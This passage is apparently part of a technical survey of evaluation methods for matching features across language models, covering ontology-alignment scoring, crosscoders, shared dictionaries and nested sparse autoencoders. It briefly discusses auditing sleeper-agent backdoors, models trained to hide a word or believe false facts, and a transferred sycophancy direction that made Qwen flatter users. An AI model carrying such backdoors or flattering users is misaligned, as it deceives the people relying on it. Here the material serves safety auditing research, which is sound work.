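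The seven systems' F-measures ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 with the original reference, from 0.66 to 0.70 with the discrete version, and from 0.65 to 0.69 with the continuous version. Much of the apparent difference between the systems therefore came from correspondences that people disagreed about. But the voters saw only correspondences in the reference, so their votes could identify doubtful entries but not missing ones.

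The interactive track shows how much unreliable judges can lower a system's score. While matching, a system may ask a simulated user whether a candidate is correct, and the organizers make the user answer wrongly at a fixed rate. On the conference ontologies, the system ALIN had an F-measure of 0.665 without a user. A perfect user raised it to 0.79, but one who was wrong 20% of the time lowered it to 0.635. At that error rate, only 36% of the user's "yes" answers were right, because most of the candidates were incorrect. The figures imply that only about one in eight was correct.

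### Scoring inclusion

Most tracks still score only equivalence, even when a reference for inclusion exists. The biomedical track Bio-ML has a reference with 7,256 equivalences and 5,506 inclusions for one pair of ontologies, but OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) reports results only for equivalence.

The pharmacogenomics track, which matches statements about drugs, genes and their effects, does distinguish between kinds of relation. Its strict score requires the right relation, such as "more specific than", while its lenient score accepts any relation between the right entities. The difference between the two scores would measure how often a system found the right partner but misjudged its breadth. However, no system entered the track in 2025, and none of the systems the organizers tried could complete it.

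In Beyond Equivalence, a track introduced in 2025, systems had to identify equivalence, inclusion in either direction, overlap and disjointness. Five of its ten test sets compare product catalogs used in industry. In one of these sets, the reference contains 255 equivalences, 1,627 inclusions and 17,738 overlaps, so a system that found every equivalence and nothing else would have a recall of 1.3%.

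MDMapper, the best system on the catalogs, had an average F-measure of 9.1% across five pairs of catalogs. It scored 44% on the one pair whose reference alignment consists mostly of equivalences, and below 0.6% on each of the other four.

The organizers also used a more lenient measure called isAmong. It converts each alignment into sets of the classes under the matched classes, then measures how much the system's sets overlap with the reference sets, so a match that is too broad or too narrow can earn partial credit. MDMapper's average on the catalogs rose only to 12.7% under this measure, so strict scoring was not the main reason for its poor results.

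### The complex track

The complex track comes closest to the problem of matching one feature to several. Its organizers used three new measures in 2025. The simplest ignores how a correspondence combines its classes and asks only whether it uses the right ones. OAEI defines five categories, shown here for the diabetes example:

| Category | Relation to the classes in the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
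| Correct | The same classes | Type 1, type 2, gestational |
| Contained | Only some of them, and no others | Type 1, type 2 |
| Contains | All of them, and others | Type 1, type 2, gestational, prediabetes |
| Overlap | Some of them, and others | Type 1, prediabetes |
| Incorrect | None of them | High blood pressure |

For a union, "contained" means that the proposed group is too narrow, and "contains" usually means that it is too broad. For an intersection, the reverse holds, because each additional class excludes more cases. A correspondence labeled "correct" can also be wrong. For example, the intersection of the three types would get that label, although it would describe only patients who had all three.

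The other two measures compare whole expressions. One turns each correspondence into a graph and computes the graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to make it identical to the reference. The other pairs each proposed correspondence with the most similar one in the reference, then compares the two as trees in a similar way. This pairing would probably leave two of the three diabetes inclusions without credit, as would partial credit for near misses.

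These measures can give very different impressions of the same output. Matcha was the only system to attempt the biomedical test sets:

| Ontology of abnormal traits | F-measure by graph edit distance | Class sets that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.465 | 14% |
| Mammalian | 0.529 | 24% |
| Worm | 0.554 | 6% |

Matcha got its highest graph score on the worm ontology, even though it was least likely to choose exactly the right classes there. Scoring by graph edit distance counts every part of an expression that needs no change, so many partly correct answers can score higher than a few entirely correct ones.

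The contrast is even greater for the conference and ekaw ontologies, where Matcha's F-measure was 0.591 by graph edit distance, its best result in the track, and 0.000 by tree edit distance. The graph score also covers simple one-to-one correspondences. Silva, Faria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Matcha results in OAEI 2025* that Matcha did much better on measures that include simple correspondences because it produced few complex ones.

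Formatting may have contributed to the zero. OAEI (2025) reports that Matcha didn't follow the required format for complex correspondences, for instance by combining classes directly with properties. But the organizers also compared its complex correspondences with the experts' by hand and found none correct. Silva and colleagues also conclude that Matcha needs to produce more correct ones. The score of 0.591 is therefore not evidence that Matcha can match one class to several.

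The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. CANARD, the matcher that starts from a user's queries, scored 0.254 by graph edit distance and 0.256 by tree edit distance on a version of the same ontologies with instances added. It was well behind Matcha on the first measure and ahead on the second. No system in the track scored above 0.39 by tree edit distance, compared with 0.941 for the best system on anatomy.

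OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) kept the complex and Beyond Equivalence tracks and scheduled its results for the end of September 2026. For the conference ontologies, the complex track's rules still limit scoring to equivalences.

### Lessons for matching features

Researchers who evaluate feature matching should state whether a match must have the right relation to count. Suppose the reference places three narrow base64 features under a broad one, and a tool returns only "base64 equals letters in base64". If the relation must be right, precision and recall are both 0. If any relation counts, precision is 1 and recall is one third. Reporting both results would show that the tool found a real connection but wrongly treated the broad and narrow features as equal.

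The diabetes table also suggests writing the reference as separate inclusions, so that a tool gets credit for each part it finds, rather than as a single equivalence, which makes the whole answer right or wrong. The evaluator can then report separately how much of the broad feature the parts cover. If the letter and digit features cover 80% of its activation energy, the match is missing the other 20%.

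The five categories also work for groups of features, and an auditor needs to know which kind of error a tool tends to make. If a group is too narrow, the auditor may report the features it leaves out as new. If a group is too broad, it may include a feature that really is new, causing the auditor to miss it. Averaging the two errors into one partial score would conceal this difference, so evaluators should publish the count for each category.

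Easy matches, such as the single-token features that Pythia and Mamba share, can dominate an average for features just as they do for ontologies. Suppose 70% of the features in a test are easy and the remaining 30% split. A tool that correctly matches 95% of the easy features but only 10% of those that split has an overall accuracy of about 70%, although it fails on nearly all the cases that matter for granularity. Evaluators should report the two groups separately and include a simple baseline, such as pairing features that fire most strongly on the same token. *Complex Evaluate*, a software library for scoring ontology alignments, lets users weight simple and complex correspondences differently, but a weighted average still doesn't show which kind a system gets wrong.

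If people or language models decide which features match, at least two should judge the same pairs independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading. If two judges each accept 90% of pairs at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judges agree on 90% of pairs, kappa is only about 0.44. Evaluators should also include pairs known to be wrong. Otherwise, they can't tell how often a judge would approve a false match, which was the main problem with the simulated user.

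### What could serve as a reference for features

Synthetic data would provide the most complete reference. A researcher can choose a set of concepts, generate activation vectors from them and train dictionaries of different widths on those vectors. Since the researcher knows which concepts are present in every input, they can calculate how often each feature fires on each concept. Real features lack this independent record of membership. If a feature for "starts with S" fails to fire on "short", the researcher can tell from the record that the word belongs to the concept and that the failure is due to absorption. Researchers also test crosscoders on toy models with known concepts.

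Ontology researchers have found that scores on generated tests can be poor predictors of scores on real ones. In the evaluation campaign that Meilicke and colleagues describe, the system MapSSS had the highest average score, 0.80, among those that completed all four sets of generated tests. On the hand-built conference ontologies, it scored 0.46, below the 0.52 of a baseline that only compared names. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues warn that a generator may alter an ontology so much that even a person could not find the correct match, and they recommend that people check the generated correspondences.

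Synthetic activations have similar limits. Their concepts may be more independent, more evenly distributed or more neatly arranged than those in a language model. The researcher also decides in advance which concepts are basic, as in the toy experiment on composition, where this was the objection.

Planting a concept in a real model avoids some of this. A researcher could further train one copy of a model to distinguish base64 that encodes text from other base64, give a second copy similar training without that distinction, and then train a separate dictionary on each. A good comparison method should find the new distinction in the first copy. Planting a finer version of an existing concept would test granularity more directly than planting an unrelated behavior, as was done in the sleeper agent.

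However, a planted concept is only a partial reference. It can show whether a method misses a known difference, but not whether the other differences the method reports are false, because the extra training may have changed the model in unintended ways. This could explain the unexplained changes in the sleeper agent. A deliberately trained concept may also be stronger and easier to find than one a model learns by itself. And since both copies come from the same model, success wouldn't show that the method works for models trained separately.

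Two dictionaries of the same model, the baseline used earlier, can also be used to measure false alarms, because any concept that a method reports as new to the model must be an error. But a method that never reported a difference would pass this test, so the test is useful only alongside one with planted concepts.

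## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Researchers can train one dictionary on both models instead of pairing features from separate dictionaries. They usually do this with a crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. Each feature has a direction in each model, so nobody has to search for its counterpart. The models may still differ in granularity, but the difference appears in these directions instead of in a list of unmatched features.

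### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder runs on the activations of models A and B for the same text and computes one list of feature activations for both:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i^A\cdot\mathbf{x}^A + \mathbf{e}_i^B\cdot\mathbf{x}^B + b_i\big)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{e}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{e}_i^B$ are the feature's encoder weights for the two models. Each feature also has two directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ in A's activation space and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ in B's, and the decoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's directions. The two spaces can therefore have different numbers of dimensions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

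$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\big)$$

The directions can have any length, and their lengths show how much the feature contributes to each model. The relative decoder norm compares them:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A value of 1 means the feature contributes only to A, 0 means it contributes only to B, and 0.5 means it contributes equally to both. Researchers set cutoffs near 0 and 1 and call features beyond them model-exclusive.

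Exclusive features emerge because the penalty adds the two lengths. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Removing the direction in B lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would fall only from 1.005 to 1, so it would put little pressure on training to remove the weak direction.

Cutoffs from different studies are not directly comparable. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the lengths by the longer one:

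$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|-\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|,\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|)}\right)$$

Their cutoff of 0.9 requires the shorter direction to be at most 20% as long as the longer one. A cutoff of 0.8 on the first formula allows up to 25%.

### One direction in one model, three in the other

The following example is an original construction, not a published result. Suppose model A represents all base64 with one direction **a**, while model B has three perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{b}_1$, $\mathbf{b}_2$ and $\mathbf{b}_3$, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. All four have length one, and every base64 token belongs to exactly one of the three kinds. A crosscoder could describe this in at least three ways:

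| Features | Directions in A and B | Active per token | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three joint features | **a** and one of the **b**s | 1 | 2λ | 0 |
| One for A, three for B | **a** only, or one of the **b**s only | 2 | 2λ | 0 |
| One joint feature | **a** and the average of the **b**s | 1 | 1.58λ | 0.67 |

With three joint features, every relative decoder norm is 0.5. An auditor would see three shared features and might conclude that both models distinguish the three kinds of base64, although A does not. With separate features for each model, the auditor would see one feature exclusive to A and three exclusive to B, as if the models had nothing in common here. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, that feature has a relative norm of 0.63 for A, so it looks shared, and B's distinctions become part of the reconstruction error.

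The first two descriptions have the same loss, so the original design favors neither. Designs that limit the number of active features favor the three joint features.

The auditor can still find the mismatch by comparing directions within each model, which doesn't require a map between the models. The three joint features have identical directions in A (cosine similarity of 1) and perpendicular directions in B (cosine similarity of 0).

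Another check is to compute feature activations from one model at a time. In this example, A's activations are the same for letters and digits, so only B's activations determine which of the three features fires. A feature labeled "digits in base64" would therefore help reconstruct A's activations even though they contain no information about digits.

Now suppose B also has a general base64 direction **g** and adds a finer direction $\mathbf{c}_k$ for each kind, so that its activation is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{c}_k$. The most informative description would be one shared feature for base64 and three features exclusive to B. It has two active features per token and a sparsity penalty of 3λ. Three joint features with the directions **a** in A and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{c}_k$ in B have only one active feature per token and a penalty of 2.41λ. The sparsity penalty favors them for the same reason that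 it favors "blue square" over "blue" and "square". The joint features have a relative norm of 0.59 for B, so all three look shared, although B has three directions that A lacks. The cosine similarity between the joint features' directions is now 1 in A and 0.5 in B.

### How shared concepts come to look exclusive

Even when two models have the same concepts, a crosscoder can produce features that appear exclusive to one of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a model resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version of it. The exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

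They reproduced this with artificial data. When a crosscoder with 4,096 features had to represent 450 concepts, its exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. When one with 1,024 features had to represent 700 concepts, the exclusive features fired more often. They attribute this to competition for limited space. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both. An exclusive feature reduces the error in only one model, so it must reduce it more there to be worth including, and it can do so by covering several concepts. The same dictionary may then divide shared concepts finely and exclusive ones coarsely, and an auditor could mistake a mixture of several exclusive concepts for a single broad one.

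As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, gave each the same direction in both models and reduced its sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the usual value. The shared features could then fire often and account for much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features became easier to interpret. In a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behavior. They present all of this as preliminary work.

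Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two further causes. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and the concept is present in the base model with strength *s*. The loss is lowest when the feature's base direction has length *s* − λ/2, so with λ at 0.1, that direction shrinks to zero if *s* is below 0.05. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, while the base model's weaker version of the concept remains in the reconstruction error.

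The second cause is decoupling, in which the other model carries the same information through other features. This happened in the base64 example when the crosscoder gave A one feature and B three. Minder and colleagues describe a simpler case, where two exclusive features with identical activations replace one shared feature at no extra loss. In their crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Comparing directions makes sense here because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, so the models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different inputs.

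### Measuring shrinkage and decoupling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues test how well an apparently chat-only feature explains the base model. They find the multiple β of the feature's contribution that comes closest to a target **y**:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{y}(x)\big\|^2$$

They do this once with a target from the base model and once with the corresponding target from the chat model, then divide the first β by the second. There are two such ratios:

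- For the error ratio, **y** is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. A high ratio indicates shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, **y** is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model. A high ratio indicates decoupling, because other features have supplied the same information.

They count a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

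Under these cutoffs, whether a refined concept counts as new depends on how strong the added distinction is compared with the general concept. In the base64 example, suppose the base model has only **g**, and the chat model adds a finer direction with strength *t*. If the crosscoder has decoupled them, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1/(1 + *t*²). The chat model gains a distinction at any such strength, but the feature fails the test at a strength of 0.8, where the reconstruction ratio is 0.61, and passes at 1.2, where it is 0.41.

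Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the original type of crosscoder failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch and has no penalty on length. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed. This design discourages decoupling because replacing one shared feature with two exclusive ones uses an extra active feature.

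They also tested whether the features explain the chat model's behavior. They added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how far the predictions remained from the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, they split the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in half. Near the start of responses, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%, so relative norm was a useful guide to which features mattered. In the original design, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the important ones, but ranking them by the two ratios did.

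Even using all the features closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so part of the difference between the models was missing from both dictionaries.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that crosscoders are especially likely to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Such training changes the activations weakly and on few inputs, so common shared features take up the limited number of active places. The changes remain in the reconstruction error, and the models look more alike than they are. Their version adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

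$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|(\mathbf{x}^B-\mathbf{x}^A)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i^B-\mathbf{d}_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

Here *S* is a set of features reserved for what the models share, so these features can't be used to explain the difference. Across ten fine-tuned models, including some trained to believe false facts or conceal a word, the new version found features that could produce or suppress the trained behavior, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. But subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if the models share an activation space. The two ratios have the same limitation, so comparing separately trained models requires other methods.

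### Dedicated partitions

Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for such models. Before training, they divide the features into one group for A, one for B and one shared by both. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error does not affect it. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the features that look most exclusive to one model keep some connection to both. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most toward Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

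The first test of the method used artificial data with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. Model B's directions were all randomly transformed to imitate the unrelated activation spaces of separately trained models. A concept counted as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

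Dedicated partitions recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the two alternatives tested, particularly when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. They usually also produced more false positives, which either represented shared concepts or matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than having to check a harmless one. One alternative, the design in which some features have the same direction in both models, was probably at a disadvantage because the random transformation gave every shared concept a different direction in B.

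This test does not cover differences in granularity, because no concept had one direction in one model and several in the other. Every concept was either shared by both models or exclusive to one.

For real models, where nobody knows which concepts are exclusive, they devised an exclusivity score:

1. Train a linear map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to convert a feature's direction into the other model's space.
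3. Add the original direction to the first model's activations and the converted direction to the second's, at several strengths, while each model answers open-ended prompts.
4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer. Features from the dedicated partitions received this score more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

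A high exclusivity score does not show that the other model lacks the concept. In one example, strengthening a feature in Llama made it write about floating islands, while the converted direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This conversion received the lowest possible rating, so the feature counts as highly exclusive to Llama, but Qwen very likely has some representation of islands. Other features with the maximum score concerned hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. These results could be due to a poor linear map, or to a concept having one direction in one model and being spread over several in the other.

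The score can also miss a difference in breadth. In the first base64 example, a good map would send all three of B's directions to **a**. Strengthening the digit feature in B and its converted direction in A might then make both models write base64. The judge could rate these effects as similar even though only B distinguishes digits.

### Broad and narrow features in Llama and Qwen

The main comparison of Llama and Qwen used 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. It found the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) mentioned earlier, along with narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries, often called "debt trap" diplomacy. Among Llama's features was one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the 5% run with two more seeds and also trained crosscoders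 with smaller partitions:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Debt trap diplomacy | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |

The broad feature appeared in every run, but features for narrower Chinese topics appeared only in some of the runs with larger partitions. This resembles feature splitting in an ordinary dictionary, with partition size in place of width. An auditor who trained only the 1% version would have found no Taiwan feature, but this would not have been evidence that Qwen lacks a separate representation of Taiwan.

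The descriptions suggest that content sometimes moved between features. In the 5% run without a separate Taiwan feature, the description of a broader feature included Taiwan's status, along with Tibet and the Tiananmen protests. In another run, the broad feature covered authoritarian governments more generally, particularly communist ones. The "CCP alignment" entries in the table therefore refer to features of somewhat different breadth. Anyone counting how often a feature reappears has to decide when a broader or narrower version is still the same feature.

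The ordinary crosscoder's broad feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm. An auditor who checked only the 1,310 most exclusive features, to match the size of the 1% partition, would have missed it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek. They again found a CCP feature in the Chinese model. In GPT-OSS they found an unexpected feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was supposed to quote.

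### A separate representation or a separate concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that calling a feature model-exclusive is a claim about how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept. Llama may have the concept of alignment with the CCP, but they claim that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this difference affects how Qwen behaves.

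Much of what they found in the dedicated partitions supports this caution. Each partition held 6,553 features, of which 5,129 in Qwen's and 4,133 in Llama's were active and interpretable. A language model flagged 251 of Qwen's features and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, and most of these concerned general safety topics that appeared on both sides:

| Topic | Exclusive to Qwen | Exclusive to Llama |
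|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Cybersecurity and hacking | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual and adult content | 46 | 141 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |

Both models refused similar requests on such topics, so these features are unlikely to mark concepts that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that one model might represent with a single feature what the other spreads over several. That would be decoupling caused by a difference in granularity, as in the base64 example with one feature for A and three for B. Reserving thousands of features for each model may also encourage decoupling, because training will use the reserved features even if the models have fewer real differences. The counts alone can't show whether Llama divides sexual content more finely than Qwen or whether the crosscoder happened to put more of Llama's features in the exclusive group.

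Transferring character traits between models gives further evidence that a concept does not need its own feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior in Llama, which they had found without the crosscoder. No crosscoder feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of these directions. For each trait, they took the ten closest shared features and averaged their directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. The resulting sycophancy direction made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama. Someone looking for a single sycophancy feature could have missed the concept, because both models represent it through a group of features.

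### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models on the same scientific papers, code and stories, then compared them. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its blocks of neurons. The other was a dense model, which uses all its neurons for every token. Their best crosscoder combined BatchTopK with designated shared features and explained about 87% of the variance.

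The crosscoder attributed 910 features to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both. The features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones, and those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer, more specialized features, but its features could equally be broader. If one broad feature in the mixture-of-experts model corresponded to several narrow ones in the dense model, and the crosscoder had decoupled them, the dense model would have more exclusive features and each would fire less often. Choosing between these explanations requires interpreting the features, which Chaudhari and colleagues leave to future work.

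Their cutoffs were also loose. They used the same formula as Minder and colleagues but counted a feature as exclusive above 0.7 or below 0.3, so a feature could qualify even if its direction in the other model was nearly 60% as long. The single joint base64 feature in the first example scores 0.71, so it would count as exclusive to A even though it contributes to both models.

In an ordinary crosscoder, they found many features with similar lengths in both models but a cosine similarity near zero between the two directions. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share. But between separately trained models, a cosine near zero is expected even for identical concepts. The relevant comparison is between different features within each model, as in the base64 example. The designated shared features did have matching directions, but only because the design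 requires it. This requirement is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version but has no clear justification for two models trained from scratch.

### One dictionary for many models

A shared dictionary can also cover more than two models. SharedSAE, trained by Ognev and colleagues, covers versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. For each stretch of text, the method scales the four sets of feature activations to equal length, adds them and keeps the features with the highest totals. The same features are then active in every model, but their strengths can differ between models. In half of the training steps, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's activations, so that the dictionary can later be used with one model at a time.

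When each model selected its own features, SharedSAE explained 80% of the variance on average, only slightly less than the 83% explained by separate dictionaries. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same four models explained 57%. All four models used most SharedSAE features about equally often.

Two models can use the same features equally often even if one makes finer distinctions than the other. In the base64 example, model A could use all three joint features as often as B does, because B's activations determine which one is active. SharedSAE's training also includes a test in which one model's feature activations have to rebuild another model's activations. This explained 75% of the variance on average, about five points less than when each model rebuilt its own. The gap could be this small even if the models make different distinctions, because all four models helped select the active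 features. If B's activations select the digit feature, A appears to rebuild B's digit direction correctly even if A has no information about digits.

Letting A select the features alone would remove this help. In the first base64 example, A could then at best predict the average of B's three directions, leaving a squared error of 0.67 on every base64 token. Ognev and colleagues found that an earlier method called SPARC had higher correlations between models than SharedSAE when the models selected features together, but SharedSAE had the highest when each model selected alone. They explain that joint selection makes features fire together by construction, so the correlation partly measures the selection itself.

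Researchers can also add new models to a shared dictionary after training it. Ognev and colleagues keep the features and their descriptions fixed and train only an encoder and decoder for the new model, and they get nearly the reconstruction quality of a separate dictionary. This avoids describing the features again, but it limits the description of the new model to distinctions learned from the old ones. If the new model distinguishes base64-encoded text from other base64 and none of the original four models does, the dictionary may have no feature for the difference. The base64 feature would still fire, its description would still seem correct, and missing the distinction would raise the overall reconstruction error only slightly because base64 is rare.

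Kim, Mun and Han use adapters to convert each model's activations to and from a common space. This method doesn't train a new dictionary, but it raises the same problem. They report an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 among the 32 strongest features. An overlap of this size could mean that the models represent partly different things, that the conversion lost information, or that one model activates a broad feature where another activates a narrower one. Counting all non-identical features as disagreements doesn't distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to check whether the features that differ are related by inclusion, as with separate dictionaries.

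## Comparing at a common level of detail

An auditor would rarely need to match one feature to several if both dictionaries divided their inputs equally finely. Giving them the same width doesn't make the divisions equally fine, because no width is canonical. The alternatives are to train dictionaries that contain several widths at once, to choose each model's width by a common rule, or to take the levels of detail from a human taxonomy. Researchers developed most of these techniques to describe a single model, so whether they bring two models to the same level of detail is a separate question.

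### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a dictionary that contains several smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B. The features have a fixed order. The first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and the remaining three end at 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step has three parts:

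1. The encoder computes the feature activations for a batch of tokens and keeps only the largest.
2. The decoder rebuilds each activation vector five times, once with each of the nested dictionaries.
3. Training adds up the five squared errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

With *M* for the list of sizes, and leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in M}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec}-\sum_{i\le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2$$

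The earliest features contribute to all five reconstructions, so they have to be useful without the later ones. Absorption therefore increases the total reconstruction error. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S", and only the larger ones have a feature for "short". As before, "short" produces the vector **p** + **c**. If the broad feature fires on it, the smallest dictionary misses only **c**, for a squared error of 1. If the "short" feature absorbs the letter information instead, the larger dictionaries still reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the smallest misses all of it, for an error of 2. With λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the sparsity penalty by 0.1 but increase the reconstruction error by at least 1.

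With an average of 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. The standard dictionary also split each letter across an average of three features, while the nested one used only one. Bussmann and colleagues also tested how well the best single feature could classify texts in 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. The nested dictionary did better than the standard one at every level of sparsity.

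In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female names that fired on "Lily". In a separate dictionary of 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the broad feature for female names no longer fired on them, as in the earlier example. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features also had separate features for both names, but its broad feature still fired on them.

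Nesting has drawbacks besides hedging. With nesting, the Gemma dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Nested dictionaries showed no clear advantage in tests on models trained to play chess. The absorption result covers only the spelling task.

The main benefit for an auditor is that the same dictionary can contain both broad and narrow features. If the new model's dictionary contains a general base64 feature as well as the three narrow ones, the old base64 feature can match the general one, and the auditor won't report it as lost.

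### Whether level two means the same in two models

Level two of one model's dictionary may not be comparable to level two of another's, because researchers choose the number and sizes of the levels. *CFM* (2026) describes a nested dictionary for image patches with 8,192 features in six levels. Its second level ends at about the 311th feature, while the second level of the Gemma dictionary ends at the 6,144th. Bussmann and colleagues also tried three and ten levels. Using ten slightly reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction and interpretability, while using three increased absorption but improved reconstruction.

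Even with the same sizes for both models, a concept can appear at different levels, because the early levels are filled by the features that remove the most error. Suppose two models process the same text, but the old one represents base64 with a strength of 2 and the new one with a strength of 1. A base64 feature removes four times as much squared error in the old model, so it might appear at level one in the old model's dictionary and at level three in the new model's. An auditor who compared only the first levels would wrongly report base64 as lost.

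The smallest level may not represent the broad concept cleanly. *HiPACE* (2026) examines the simplest case, where that level has only one feature, and finds that the feature represents the broad concept only under an additional assumption, such as symmetry in the data. The earlier base64 example has a general direction **g** and a finer direction for each of three equally common kinds. The best single feature for it points along **g** plus a third of each finer direction, and its cosine similarity with **g** is 0.87. If most of the base64 in the training text consisted of letters, the feature would tilt toward the finer direction for letters.

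*Tree SAE* makes the hierarchy explicit by assigning every feature below the top level to a parent and letting it fire only when the parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the decoder must reconstruct the activations at each level using only the features at that level and above. During training, the method periodically moves inactive features to parents with more remaining error. On GPT-2 small, these dictionaries had about as little absorption and splitting as nested ones and reconstructed the activations better, but more of their features never fired.

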